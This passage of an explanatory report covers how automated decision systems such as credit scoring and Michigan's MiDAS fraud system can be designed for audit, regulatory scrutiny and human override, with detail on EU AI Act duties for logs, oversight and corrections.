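# Designing Automated Decision Systems for Audit, Regulation and Human Override

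## Automated decisions and the people who check them

An automated decision system consists of software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or transactions, and the human steps around it. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies to pay or stop benefits, employers to screen job applicants, and health insurers to route claims. Some systems follow handwritten rules, while others use a machine-learning model trained on past cases. A wrong decision can deprive someone of money, work or medical care, so people who had no part in building the system, such as auditors, regulators and judges, also need to check it. How much they can find out and correct depends heavily on what the designers chose to record and which controls they built.

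The definition uses the words "largely determines" to include software that formally only supports a decision. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, point out that most of these systems work this way, with the software computing a number and a human interpreting it. In practice, the number can still settle the decision. The Austrian energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft bought credit scores from the agency KSV1870, which described them as mere recommendations. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that one customer applied at 13:25 on 17 October 2023, received a welcome message at 13:29 and was refused at 13:30. The privacy group noyb complained on the customer's behalf, and in September 2025 the Austrian Data Protection Authority ruled KSV1870's fully automated scoring unlawful, on evidence that the supplier had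 relied on the score alone. A definition limited to software that issues the final refusal would have excluded KSV1870.

The decision chain is the sequence of data, models, rules, software agents and people that leads to one outcome. It starts with data collection, often years earlier and in another organisation, and ends with the notice the affected person receives.

### A lender and one refused applicant

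Consider an invented lender in the European Union that decides 10,000 credit applications a day. Its decision chain has six steps:

1. The applicant fills in an online form. The lender fetches her file from a credit agency and, with her permission, a list of payments into her bank account.
2. Software turns this material into a set of inputs, such as monthly income and existing debts.
3. A model estimates the probability that she will default within twelve months.
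4. Business rules act on the estimate. Below 4% the lender approves, above 6% it refuses, and anything between goes to a human reviewer.
5. For those middling cases only, the reviewer reads the file and decides.
6. Software sends a notice with the outcome and a reason from a fixed list.

On an ordinary day, the rules settle 9,500 applications and reviewers decide the 500 middling ones, because checking every application by hand would take too many staff. Unsere Wasserkraft, which received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, told the Austrian authority that checking them by hand at 30 minutes each would take about 18 full-time employees. At that pace, the lender would need 625 people on eight-hour shifts to check all 10,000 of its daily applications, compared with about 31 for the 500 that reviewers handle now.

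One applicant asks for €8,000 to replace a car. She has two part-time jobs, but the software in step 2 picks up wages from only one of them, so it understates her income. The model puts her risk of default at 6.8%, the rules reject her application within seconds, and the notice gives "insufficient creditworthiness" as the reason. No reviewer opens her file, and nobody at the lender knows about the error.

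Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit, and when the customers asked why, the company did not give them the information that the law requires. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and had worked to improve its handling of such requests.

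### Michigan's fraud findings

A much larger failure took place in Michigan, where the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system named MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) from October 2013 to August 2015 to find and punish benefit fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Software compared the wages that employers reported with the weeks in which people had drawn benefits. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over thirteen weeks, so someone who worked in January and drew benefits in March appeared to have done both at once. A mismatch triggered a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper, and the system treated silence as intentional fraud. It also treated some answers as intentional fraud, including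 "I needed the money", even from people who had denied any intent to deceive. Claimants then received notices, followed by penalties of up to four times the overpayment and then the seizure of their tax refunds and wages.

The state later reviewed its own findings. In the first results, reported by Associated Press (2017), reviewers overturned 20,965 (93%) of 22,427 findings that the computer had made by itself. After the full review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had reversed 85% of 40,195 findings resolved by computer, and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. These two percentages cover only people who had not appealed.

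These are error rates for findings of fraud, which require intent. The agency said most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat.

The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the benefit of having a person involved, because the cases were not assigned at random. Staff who made findings could apply the same if-then rules as the software. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, whatever else the file contained. Staff had also let through many errors. In an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency traced 72% of its reversals to the averaging of wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

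Even the number of automated cases is uncertain. The 40,195 make up 64% of the findings in the full review, yet the agency had also estimated that only about 14.8% of findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication". The District Court remarked that the parties did not use that term consistently. The records were of limited help. MiDAS put the word "batch" beside stages the software had completed and an employee's name beside those a person had completed, but a name showed only that someone had edited the file, not that anyone had weighed the claimant's side.

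### Who does the checking

An auditor is anyone who checks a system against a standard, from inside or outside the organisation. Internal auditors work for the organisation and can catch faults before a system goes live. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Outside auditors include audit firms, researchers, civil-society groups and, in the European Union, notified bodies, which member states designate to assess certain products before they reach the market. If an outside audit begins only after deployment, harm can spread while the auditors work.

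Regulators, unlike auditors, have legal power to demand evidence and order changes. Sector regulators specialize in one line of business. The lender's is a financial supervisor, and the Michigan agency's was the US Department of Labor, which concluded in November 2015 that the agency's practices broke the Social Security Act in six ways. Data protection authorities, such as those in Hamburg and Austria, oversee the use of personal data in all sectors.

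Public audit offices examine government bodies, so the private lender would not normally be audited by one. Michigan's Auditor General did useful work on MiDAS by looking at appeals, which it could do without access to the software. The office found that judges had affirmed computer-made fraud findings in only 8% of the appeals over alleged misrepresentation, the Associated Press reported.

Courts check only the decisions that claimants bring to them, usually late. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund the following June, then declared its own finding void in September 2015 and paid him back. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could sue the state for damages. In January 2024 a court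 approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost homes or gone bankrupt (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Other claimants were less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court cleared two agency supervisors because no earlier case had made clear to them that such forms and appeal procedures were inadequate, but it did not decide whether the forms were lawful.

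In Michigan, claimants sued in April 2015, and that August the agency switched off automated fraud findings, which the system had been making for almost two years. By then the Auditor General had reported on one part of the problem, the agency's handling of undeliverable mail. The Labor Department's report and the main audit came after the automated findings had stopped.

### Seeing, overriding and stopping

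People who speak of "oversight" of an automated system may mean any of three powers. One is the power to see: to obtain records, ask questions and run tests. Another is the power to override, that is, to change, reject or reverse a single decision. The last is the power to stop the system, or to limit it, for everyone. They often sit with different people, as they would at the lender:

| Who | See | Override one refusal | Stop or limit the system |
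|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | The file on the screen | Yes, in cases that reach the reviewer | No |
| Head of credit risk | All records | Yes | Yes |
| Internal auditor | All records | No | No, but reports to the board |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens | No | No, but can publish or withhold an opinion |
| Data protection authority | Whatever it demands under its legal powers | Can order the lender to honour the applicant's rights | Can restrict or ban the processing |
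| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Yes, if the applicant sues | Sometimes, by injunction |

Mixing these up leads to poor design. A reviewer who can reverse a refusal controls one case but cannot see the other 9,999 that day, so a fault that affects hundreds of applicants looks like an occasional oddity. An auditor with full access to the records may spot the pattern in an afternoon but be unable to help any applicant. In Michigan, an administrative law judge could undo one claimant's fraud finding, but the if-then rules still applied to the next claimant until the agency's managers turned them off.

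### Four words for being open to scrutiny

Writers often use transparency, explainability, auditability and reviewability interchangeably. Verma and colleagues distinguish the first three. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability concerns making the system's workings understandable to people. Auditability means that the system and the processes around it can be systematically and independently evaluated against a set standard, which may be possible even when the model is hard to explain. They treat reviewability, which means having records good enough for an outsider to judge the whole decision process, as part of auditability. There is a case for keeping it separate, because an auditor may test a system thoroughly today and still not learn why it refused someone in March if nobody kept the records.

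Someone could find the missing wages only if they could trace the applicant's income figure back to the bank data behind it. Without that, the lender could be transparent by publishing a long description of its model, and explain its decision by telling her which inputs counted most against her, and still not reveal the missing wages.

Disclosure alone reveals less about a system than many people expect, and source code is the usual example. Hauer and colleagues distinguish between the code that builds a machine-learning model from data and the code that applies the finished model to new cases. Neither is enough to understand how the system behaves, because the model also depends on settings that usually sit outside the code, on the training data and, for some procedures, on the order in which the data went in. An auditor often learns more by feeding the model made-up cases and observing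 what comes out, without looking inside it. Hauer and colleagues call this kind of access inspectability, to distinguish it from the disclosure of documents.

### The reviewability framework

The fullest account of reviewability comes from Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. Their starting point is administrative law, the body of law under which courts review the decisions of officials. A judge in such a case cannot inspect the official's brain. The judge looks at what the official had the power to decide, which facts the official considered and whether the procedure was fair, and for that the judge needs records. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same approach to automated decisions, and divide the process into four stages:

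- **Commissioning**, in which an organisation defines the problem, assesses the likely effects and orders or buys a system. For the lender, this is where someone chose the 6% limit and, one hopes, wrote down why.
- **Model building**, which takes in the collection and preparation of data, and the training and testing of the model.
- **Decision-making**, in which the organisation puts the system to use, decides real cases and acts on the results. The applicant's inputs, her score, the rule that refused her and the notice all belong here.
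- **Investigation**, in which auditors and others examine what happened and the organisation discloses what they need.

At each stage, the organisation keeps technical logs and organisational records, such as who approved what. Together, these should let an outsider assess both a single decision and the whole process.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that explaining the model is not enough, because the model is only one part of the process and a decision can go wrong, or break the law, at any point. For example, even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model's calculation would give the refused applicant's low income as the reason, when her income was not in fact too low for the loan.

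MiDAS is a stronger example of this, since its fraud findings came from if-then rules that any programmer could have read. The failures lay around those rules, in the decision to spread wages evenly over a quarter, the letters sent to outdated addresses, and the decision to treat not replying as guilt. An investigator would have found evidence of the two decisions in commissioning and design records, and of the outdated addresses in the agency's returned mail.

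What to record under the framework depends on the system, its field and its purpose, so Cobbe and colleagues do not provide a list. They acknowledge that some methods for keeping and presenting these records still need work. Hauer and colleagues sort their proposed mechanisms into low-cost and high-cost groups, and argue that any demand for disclosure or access should be proportionate to its cost. A lender making 10,000 decisions a day cannot keep usable records of everything about each one, so it has to know which questions its auditors and regulators will ask.

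## What auditors and regulators need to find out

An outside auditor first settles which system and period the audit covers and which standard the lender ought to meet. She then requests evidence, picks some cases and reconstructs each one from the application form to the notice. She also tests controls, for instance by checking whether anyone acts when the income software cannot identify a payment. Finally, she writes findings, which the lender's lawyers may dispute line by line. How well she can do any of this depends on what the system's designers built, so they have good reason to study auditors as they would any other group of users.

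Even deciding what to audit can be difficult, because auditors cannot examine systems they don't know about. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the public Algorithm Register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

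### Where audit work gets stuck

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who carry out AI audits or build tools for them. The 27 interviews were with staff at technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups, 22 of them in North America and five in Europe. The researchers found interviewees through referrals and their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the profession. They also collected 390 audit tools and sorted them by the stage of an audit at which people use them.

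Nearly half of the tools help auditors set or manage standards, and about 30% measure a model's performance. Two help auditors communicate results, and only about a dozen give them controlled access to an operator's data or models, even though access to data was one of the difficulties interviewees raised most often. Operators often did not fully disclose where their data came from, which version of a model was running or why they had designed the model as they did.

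Auditors still had difficulty after they got the data. A government auditor said "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to join them, and which measures to draw from them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed for managing or processing audit data. This suggests that an up-to-date, plain description of every field in the lender's data may save an auditor more time than a polished dashboard.

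Some of the journalists in the study preferred to study systems from outside. One argued that inside access can be a trap, because the operator controls what journalists see, and that a system's outputs are what affect people's lives. Working from outside suits a website whose pages anyone can collect better than it suits a lender, because each applicant sees only her own notice and an outsider would need many applicants to share theirs before any pattern appeared.

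### Evidence that stands up in a legal case

Regulators also face the problem that an undesirable practice may not be illegal. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the European Union between January and April 2025 about software that detects deceptive design. Deceptive design manipulates the users of websites and apps, for example with a countdown timer that creates false urgency. Six of the practitioners worked at consumer protection or data protection agencies, and the others at a policy-making body, a business and a non-governmental organisation.

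The interviewees described a process that starts with guidance to businesses. Regulators then sweep large numbers of websites, screen the results, gather more information about a few of them, establish a breach of the law, take action and check that the business has changed its practice. Many cases drop out before the end. One consumer protection official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years".

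In the early steps, a rough indication is enough. Later, someone has to match the facts to a particular article of law, and the interviewees did not trust software to do that. The regulator may also need facts that only the business can see. For example, it can't tell whether a message that only two items remain in stock is true without getting the stock records from the business. In the case of the refused applicant, a chart showing that the lender's model is less accurate for people with two jobs would give a data protection authority a reason to investigate. To establish a breach, the authority would need her income figure, the payments behind it and the legal duty to keep personal data accurate.

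A regulator's own tools have to meet a similar standard, because a business that faces a fine can challenge every step. Interviewees spoke of a "chain of proof" and wanted tools whose code and results others could examine. If nobody can trace how a tool reached its result, the regulator has to establish the same facts again by other means. Such a tool can still supply leads. One official found that a large language model flagged more possible deceptive patterns than staff did, though staff sometimes disagreed with it. Rossi and Parkin also reviewed nine detection tools from academic research and found that the data these tools collect usually lacks the timestamps regulators need. Only four of the nine looked for breaches of the law, and those four checked only cookie banners.

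Nine interviews about websites are not enough to establish what a banking supervisor needs. But the reasons these officials gave, mainly appeals and limited staff, apply to most regulators.

### What public audit offices examine

Public audit offices have gone furthest in turning such concerns into a fixed list of checks. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit consulted many government organisations and drew up a framework of basic requirements for algorithms, because the government had none. The following year it applied the framework to nine algorithms in use, chosen for their impact on the public, their risk and their variety. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The full report, published in Dutch under the office's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, has five headings: governance and accountability,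 model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

Many of the failures reported in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) had little to do with sophisticated models. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what, and it could not check for itself that the algorithm judged correctly. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The three algorithms that passed match traffic fines to vehicle registrations, check benefit payments and decide whether people are medically fit to drive, so an algorithm whose decisions have serious consequences can still meet the requirements.

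The office has since audited other systems, including iTrechter, police software that searches data from roadside cameras and other sensors for signs of crime. The software uses profiles, which are sets of characteristics that trigger an alert, or "hit", and officers decide which hits to follow up. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) covers the auditors' tests of 48 risks in the system, most of which the police controlled well or in part. However, the police did not generally track what became of the hits, so nobody could establish how many had led to anything. They had also never carried out the legally required privacy impact assessment. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which answers questions from parliament, adds that for about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly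 justified the personal data used. The police also could not always demonstrate that the system was secure, because some of its software was too old.

Dutch Customs had similar trouble showing results. It uses hundreds of profiles to select shipments of military goods, and civilian goods with military uses, for inspection. In Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), the auditors could not tell how effective the profiles were. Staff had set up one profile incorrectly, and all but one of its hits came from that incorrect setup. Some other profiles produced one hit or none in 2024.

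Audit offices in Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have also written a joint guide to auditing machine learning. The German office's announcement, the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, says the guide draws on research, earlier audits of ordinary software projects and pilot audits of machine learning, and includes a catalogue for auditors to use. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* says models are usually part of larger IT systems, so auditors may need to examine those systems as well. The Dutch findings on staff access support this. Demand for the guide was modest at first. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* says the British office was not finding many examples of machine learning in public decision-making, though it expected more.

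### From a question to a requirement

A framework like the Dutch one lists the areas the lender should cover, but not what to store. To decide that, the lender's designers can start from the questions people will ask. In the 2026 study *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, researchers showed four e-commerce practitioners some audit records and asked which questions an audit should answer, and only then showed them a dashboard. This order is a useful precaution, because people who see the dashboard first may limit themselves to questions it can answer.

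For each question, the designers identify the fact that would answer it, the record that would hold that fact and the step in the decision chain that must create the record. They then add a time limit and write the result as a testable requirement.

Suppose the lender lowered its refusal limit from 7% to 6% on a Monday and refused the applicant on Tuesday. Under the old limit, her risk score of 6.8% would have sent her file to a reviewer, who might have noticed the second wage. An auditor therefore needs the rules that were in force at the minute of the refusal, which may differ from today's. The requirement could be: "Given a decision number, an employee who did not build the system can retrieve the exact rules and model version within one hour."

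The same method gives the lender the following list. The times are targets the lender might set for itself, and the law may impose others.

| Question | Evidence | Who asks | Answer within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where did the income figure come from, and was it right? | The bank payments received, and which of them the software counted as wages | Data protection authority, court | 1 working day |
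| 2. Which versions of the rules and model applied? | Version numbers in the decision record, and archived copies | Any auditor or regulator | 1 hour |
| 3. Who chose the 6% limit, and why? | The approval, the tests behind it and any objections | Financial supervisor, internal auditor | 5 working days |
| 4. Did the model, a rule or a person settle the outcome? | The score, the rule that refused her and the time of each step | Data protection authority, court | 1 hour |
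| 5. Who could have intervened, and did anyone? | Staff permissions on that day, and a log of who opened or changed the file | Data protection authority | 1 working day |
| 6. Did the notice give the real reason? | The notice as sent, and the table that links rules to reasons | Data protection authority, court | 1 working day |
| 7. Did the lender treat similar people alike? | Inputs and outcomes for all applicants, in searchable form | Financial supervisor | 10 working days |
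| 8. How many others did the same fault affect? | A search for wages that the software missed | Financial supervisor, outside auditor | 2 working days |
| 9. Has the check on income data ever caught an error? | Its alerts, and what staff did about each one | Internal auditor | 5 working days |
| 10. What did the lender do once it knew? | Complaints, corrections, new decisions and letters to those affected | Financial supervisor, internal auditor | 5 working days |

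The lender has one hour to answer a question if an employee only has to look something up, and ten days if an analyst has to compare large groups. Question 8 also requires a large search, but its limit is shorter because the software keeps refusing people while the lender looks for the answer.

For this applicant, the answer to question 5 is that no reviewer had the chance, because the rules refused her within seconds. An organisation chart with a head of credit risk at the top would give the impression that someone did. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which covers software that carries out tasks with some independence, argues that companies can demonstrate human oversight only with case-by-case records of people using their authority, not with a description of how oversight should work. The lender also needs to know who had that authority at the time. The six Dutch organisations that could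 not list who had access to their algorithms would have struggled to answer even that.

Question 7 is easy to answer incorrectly, because an auditor could run a competent fairness test on the lender's processed data and find no fault. Suppose the applicant earns €1,900 a month from her two jobs, but the software recorded only €1,100. If the supervisor compares her with people who have one job and a recorded income of €1,100, the supervisor will find that the lender treated them all alike. The fault is visible only in a comparison with people who really earn €1,900, which is possible only if the lender kept the payments that its software failed to count.

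Some questions are about the records themselves. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a grading scheme for outside assessors, in which the highest grade for explanations goes to an organisation that gives a comprehensive one for every decision. Assessors also look for a record of past audits that shows who did each audit, what they recommended and what the organisation decided. The lender could provide this record by adding audit findings to the evidence for question 10.

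### Where their needs conflict

The people in the third column of the table want different kinds of records. A supervisor looks for patterns. She may find that the lender refuses 30% of applicants with two jobs and 20% of those with one, which justifies an inquiry but does not prove that any particular refusal was wrong. A court hearing the applicant's case needs her income figure and her notice, and the refusal rate for other people may not matter. The internal auditor wants to know whether the check on income data worked, and he cannot determine from one wrong figure whether the check fails once a year or every day.

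These differences affect how the lender stores its records. The supervisor needs the same fields in the same format over several years to search for patterns. The court needs the documents as they were on the day, including anything that did not fit the format. A lender that keeps only tables may lose the unexplained payment that proves the applicant right, and nobody can count the cases like hers if it keeps only scanned files. It probably has to keep both and link them by decision number, which costs more.

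Sending everything to everyone does not resolve the conflict. Several officials who spoke to Rossi and Parkin worried about receiving more data than their agencies could process. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) argues that access to the evidence behind an audit report written by a language model is not enough, because readers must also be able to check that the evidence is relevant. The experiment tested whether such reports rely on internal evidence from the wrong case. Human auditors could make the same mistake with a folder of unlabelled files, and putting a decision number on every item would make it easier to catch.

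The lender's engineers also want to know in advance what an auditor plans to test so that they can prepare the data, but she may need to keep this secret. Ojewale and colleagues found that operators who provide access often require auditors to declare their purpose first, which may compromise the study. If the lender's staff can see which 50 files the auditor has chosen, they can tidy those files before she opens them. She therefore needs a way to select and read cases without going through the team whose work she is checking.

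Finally, a supervisor checking whether the lender treats ethnic groups equally needs data on ethnicity, but a data protection authority may prefer that the lender not hold it. No record format can resolve this conflict, so the lender has to ask both authorities before it starts building.

### Evidence made for show

Some critics would object to designing systems for inspectors at all, because a company may learn to produce whatever satisfies inspectors without improving its decisions. Ojewale and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for audits that lend respectability to unethical practices. One of their examples is a team that measures how accurately software predicts "criminality" without asking whether anyone should be predicting it. They also warn that internal audits, despite better access, may give false assurance. One interviewee from a campaign group complained that the people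 given access are usually those willing to praise the technology.

Government organisations have an incentive to understate the risk of their AI systems, even where nobody intends to deceive. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that these organisations assess the risk of their own systems. They can avoid some requirements by classifying a system as minimal risk, and they put most of their systems in that class.

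The best reply is to ask for evidence that a control changed something. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), written for companies that build the most advanced models, suggests that auditors look for documented cases in which a company's safety framework stopped or materially altered a decision, and compare actual decisions with the company's stated limits. The lender's internal auditor would look for applications that the check on income data had held back, then see what staff did with them. The lender handles about 3.65 million applications a year, so if the check never held one back, it is almost certainly not working, however well someone has documented it.

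Managers who know about the test can stage a few interventions, so the auditor has to choose the cases and follow some of them through to the outcome. The test also would not satisfy a critic who thinks the software should not exist. But it separates controls that work from those that exist only on paper better than a list of required documents can, as the two Dutch audits of 2026 illustrate. Customs had a written procedure for evaluating its profiles against what inspectors found. In the evaluations that the Algemene Rekenkamer saw, however, staff had mainly counted hits and inspections and had not looked at the findings. The police had no privacy impact assessment for iTrechter, which was a real breach, but a public prosecutor had to approve each profile before the police used it, and no profile could run for more than a year.

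## What the law requires of records, oversight and access

The lender chose the time limits in its list of ten questions, but the law adds other duties, most of them worded too generally for an engineer to test. The EU AI Act has the longest list of duties, which it divides between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds a credit model for its own use is both. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

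Some automated decision systems may fall outside the Act. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, covers software that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Michigan's MiDAS applied if-then rules that people had written, so a system like it might not count. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, does not distinguish between systems that infer and systems that follow written rules.

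### When the AI Act's duties start

The duties for credit scoring and similar uses were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and the duties for those systems start on 2 August 2028.

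Official pages give several dates for this regulation. The European Parliament voted on 16 June, the date on its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council agreed on 29 June. Both signed the text on 8 July, the date in the regulation's title, and it entered into force on 27 July.

Supporters of the delay argue that companies could not yet know how to comply. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the old date risked raising costs significantly. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), says the postponement will prevent legal uncertainty. Members approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

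In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time. People affected by the decisions have the opposite complaint, since they wait sixteen months longer for the same protection. The case for delay seems strongest for duties that depend on a technical standard, such as testing a model's accuracy. A company can keep its logs for six months or give a reviewer a working override without such a standard.

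The rule on older systems could matter more than the sixteen-month delay. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender launches its system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the system could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

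The regulation does not explain how large a design change must be to end the exemption. Lowering the refusal limit from 7% to 6% might not be significant, while retraining the model on new data might be. The preamble does not settle the question, because one passage requires the design to remain "unchanged" and another says a "significant change" ends the exemption. A lender that wants to rely on the exemption therefore needs a dated record of every design change and its reasons for treating each one as minor.

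### Logs and how long to keep them

*Article 12* of the amended EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after launch, and support the deployer's monitoring.

The Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the designers have to work back from the three purposes:

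- To identify risks and modifications, the lender can log each new version of the model, the rules and the income software, and each payment that the software could not classify.
- For the provider's monitoring, it can log each risk estimate in a form that analysts can later compare with whether the customer repaid.
- For the deployer's monitoring, it can log alerts and what staff did about them.

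Article 12 refers to the AI system but does not specify whether the logs must also cover the business rules and human steps around the model. If the lender logged only the model, it would have a record of the applicant's 6.8% but not of the rule that turned it into a refusal. Logging standards may settle some of these details. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start, so a log format that can take new fields would be wise.

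Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it, although other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. They must keep only the logs they control, so a deployer that rents its software should settle in the contract who holds the logs and how to get them. Financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

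Six months is short compared with the time disputes take. Unsere Wasserkraft refused its customer in October 2023, and the Austrian authority ruled in September 2025. If the companies had deleted their logs after six months, the evidence would have been gone about seventeen months before the ruling. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the lender cannot store everything forever. It needs a separate, justified retention period for each kind of record. It also needs a legal hold, a function that suspends deletion for a disputed case.

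The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Companies can test this by asking an employee each quarter to retrieve the complete log of one decision from five months earlier.

### People who can override and stop the system

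The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

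Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. They must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Engineers can turn the override into a fairly precise requirement. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, the new outcome has to replace the old one everywhere, including in any unsent notice and any database that has already copied the refusal. The stop is harder to specify because the Act does not define a safe state. If the lender halts its model, the software could hold the waiting applications, refuse them all or pass them to an older model. Holding them is probably safest, provided someone tells the applicants. Trading and vehicle rules are more specific about stopping.

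Article 14 does not require a person to examine every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for police and border control. The lender could probably comply while its rules still decided 9,500 applications a day and no one reviewed the application with the missing wage. The Act also sets no measure of whether safeguards against automation bias work, so a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, even if reviewers rarely disagree with the score.

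Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP, the evidence of oversight consists of a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The lender could store the first four as a dated entry for each system and link each intervention to the entry in force at the time.

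A deployer with reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. Software that decides applications outside office hours therefore needs someone on call with the authority to switch it off immediately.

Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative". The applicant's income was relevant to the loan, but the figure was wrong, so the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate fits her case better.

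### Corrections and orders from authorities

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, depending on the fault, and tell distributors and deployers. If the fault also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. A company that sells credit software to forty banks can do this quickly only if it knows which version each bank runs and can return each one to an earlier version that worked.

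The fault often lies with a supplier. The lender's income software might come from another company, which may be the only one that knows how it classifies wages. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Dutch National Office for Identity Data outsourced its passport-photograph algorithm without such clarity. For the lender, the agreement should at least cover logs, advance notice of new versions and help with investigations.

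Authorities can also force a correction. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, evaluates an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, which cannot exceed 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system on the national market.

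In fifteen working days, or about three weeks, the lender receives some 210,000 applications, more than its reviewers could handle by hand. The lender needs a fallback it has already tested, such as an older model, a smaller range of loans or a queue with an accurate estimate of the waiting time.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which this power applies, since the delay covers only the chapter with the high-risk duties. An authority can already act, but the order depends on a breach of the Act, and until December 2027 a credit-scoring company has few duties under the Act that it could breach.

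### What authorities may see

The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid in which national authorities supervise AI systems with central support. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a lender's authority is normally its financial supervisor, though a member state may choose another body.

The Act opens different kinds of material on different terms:

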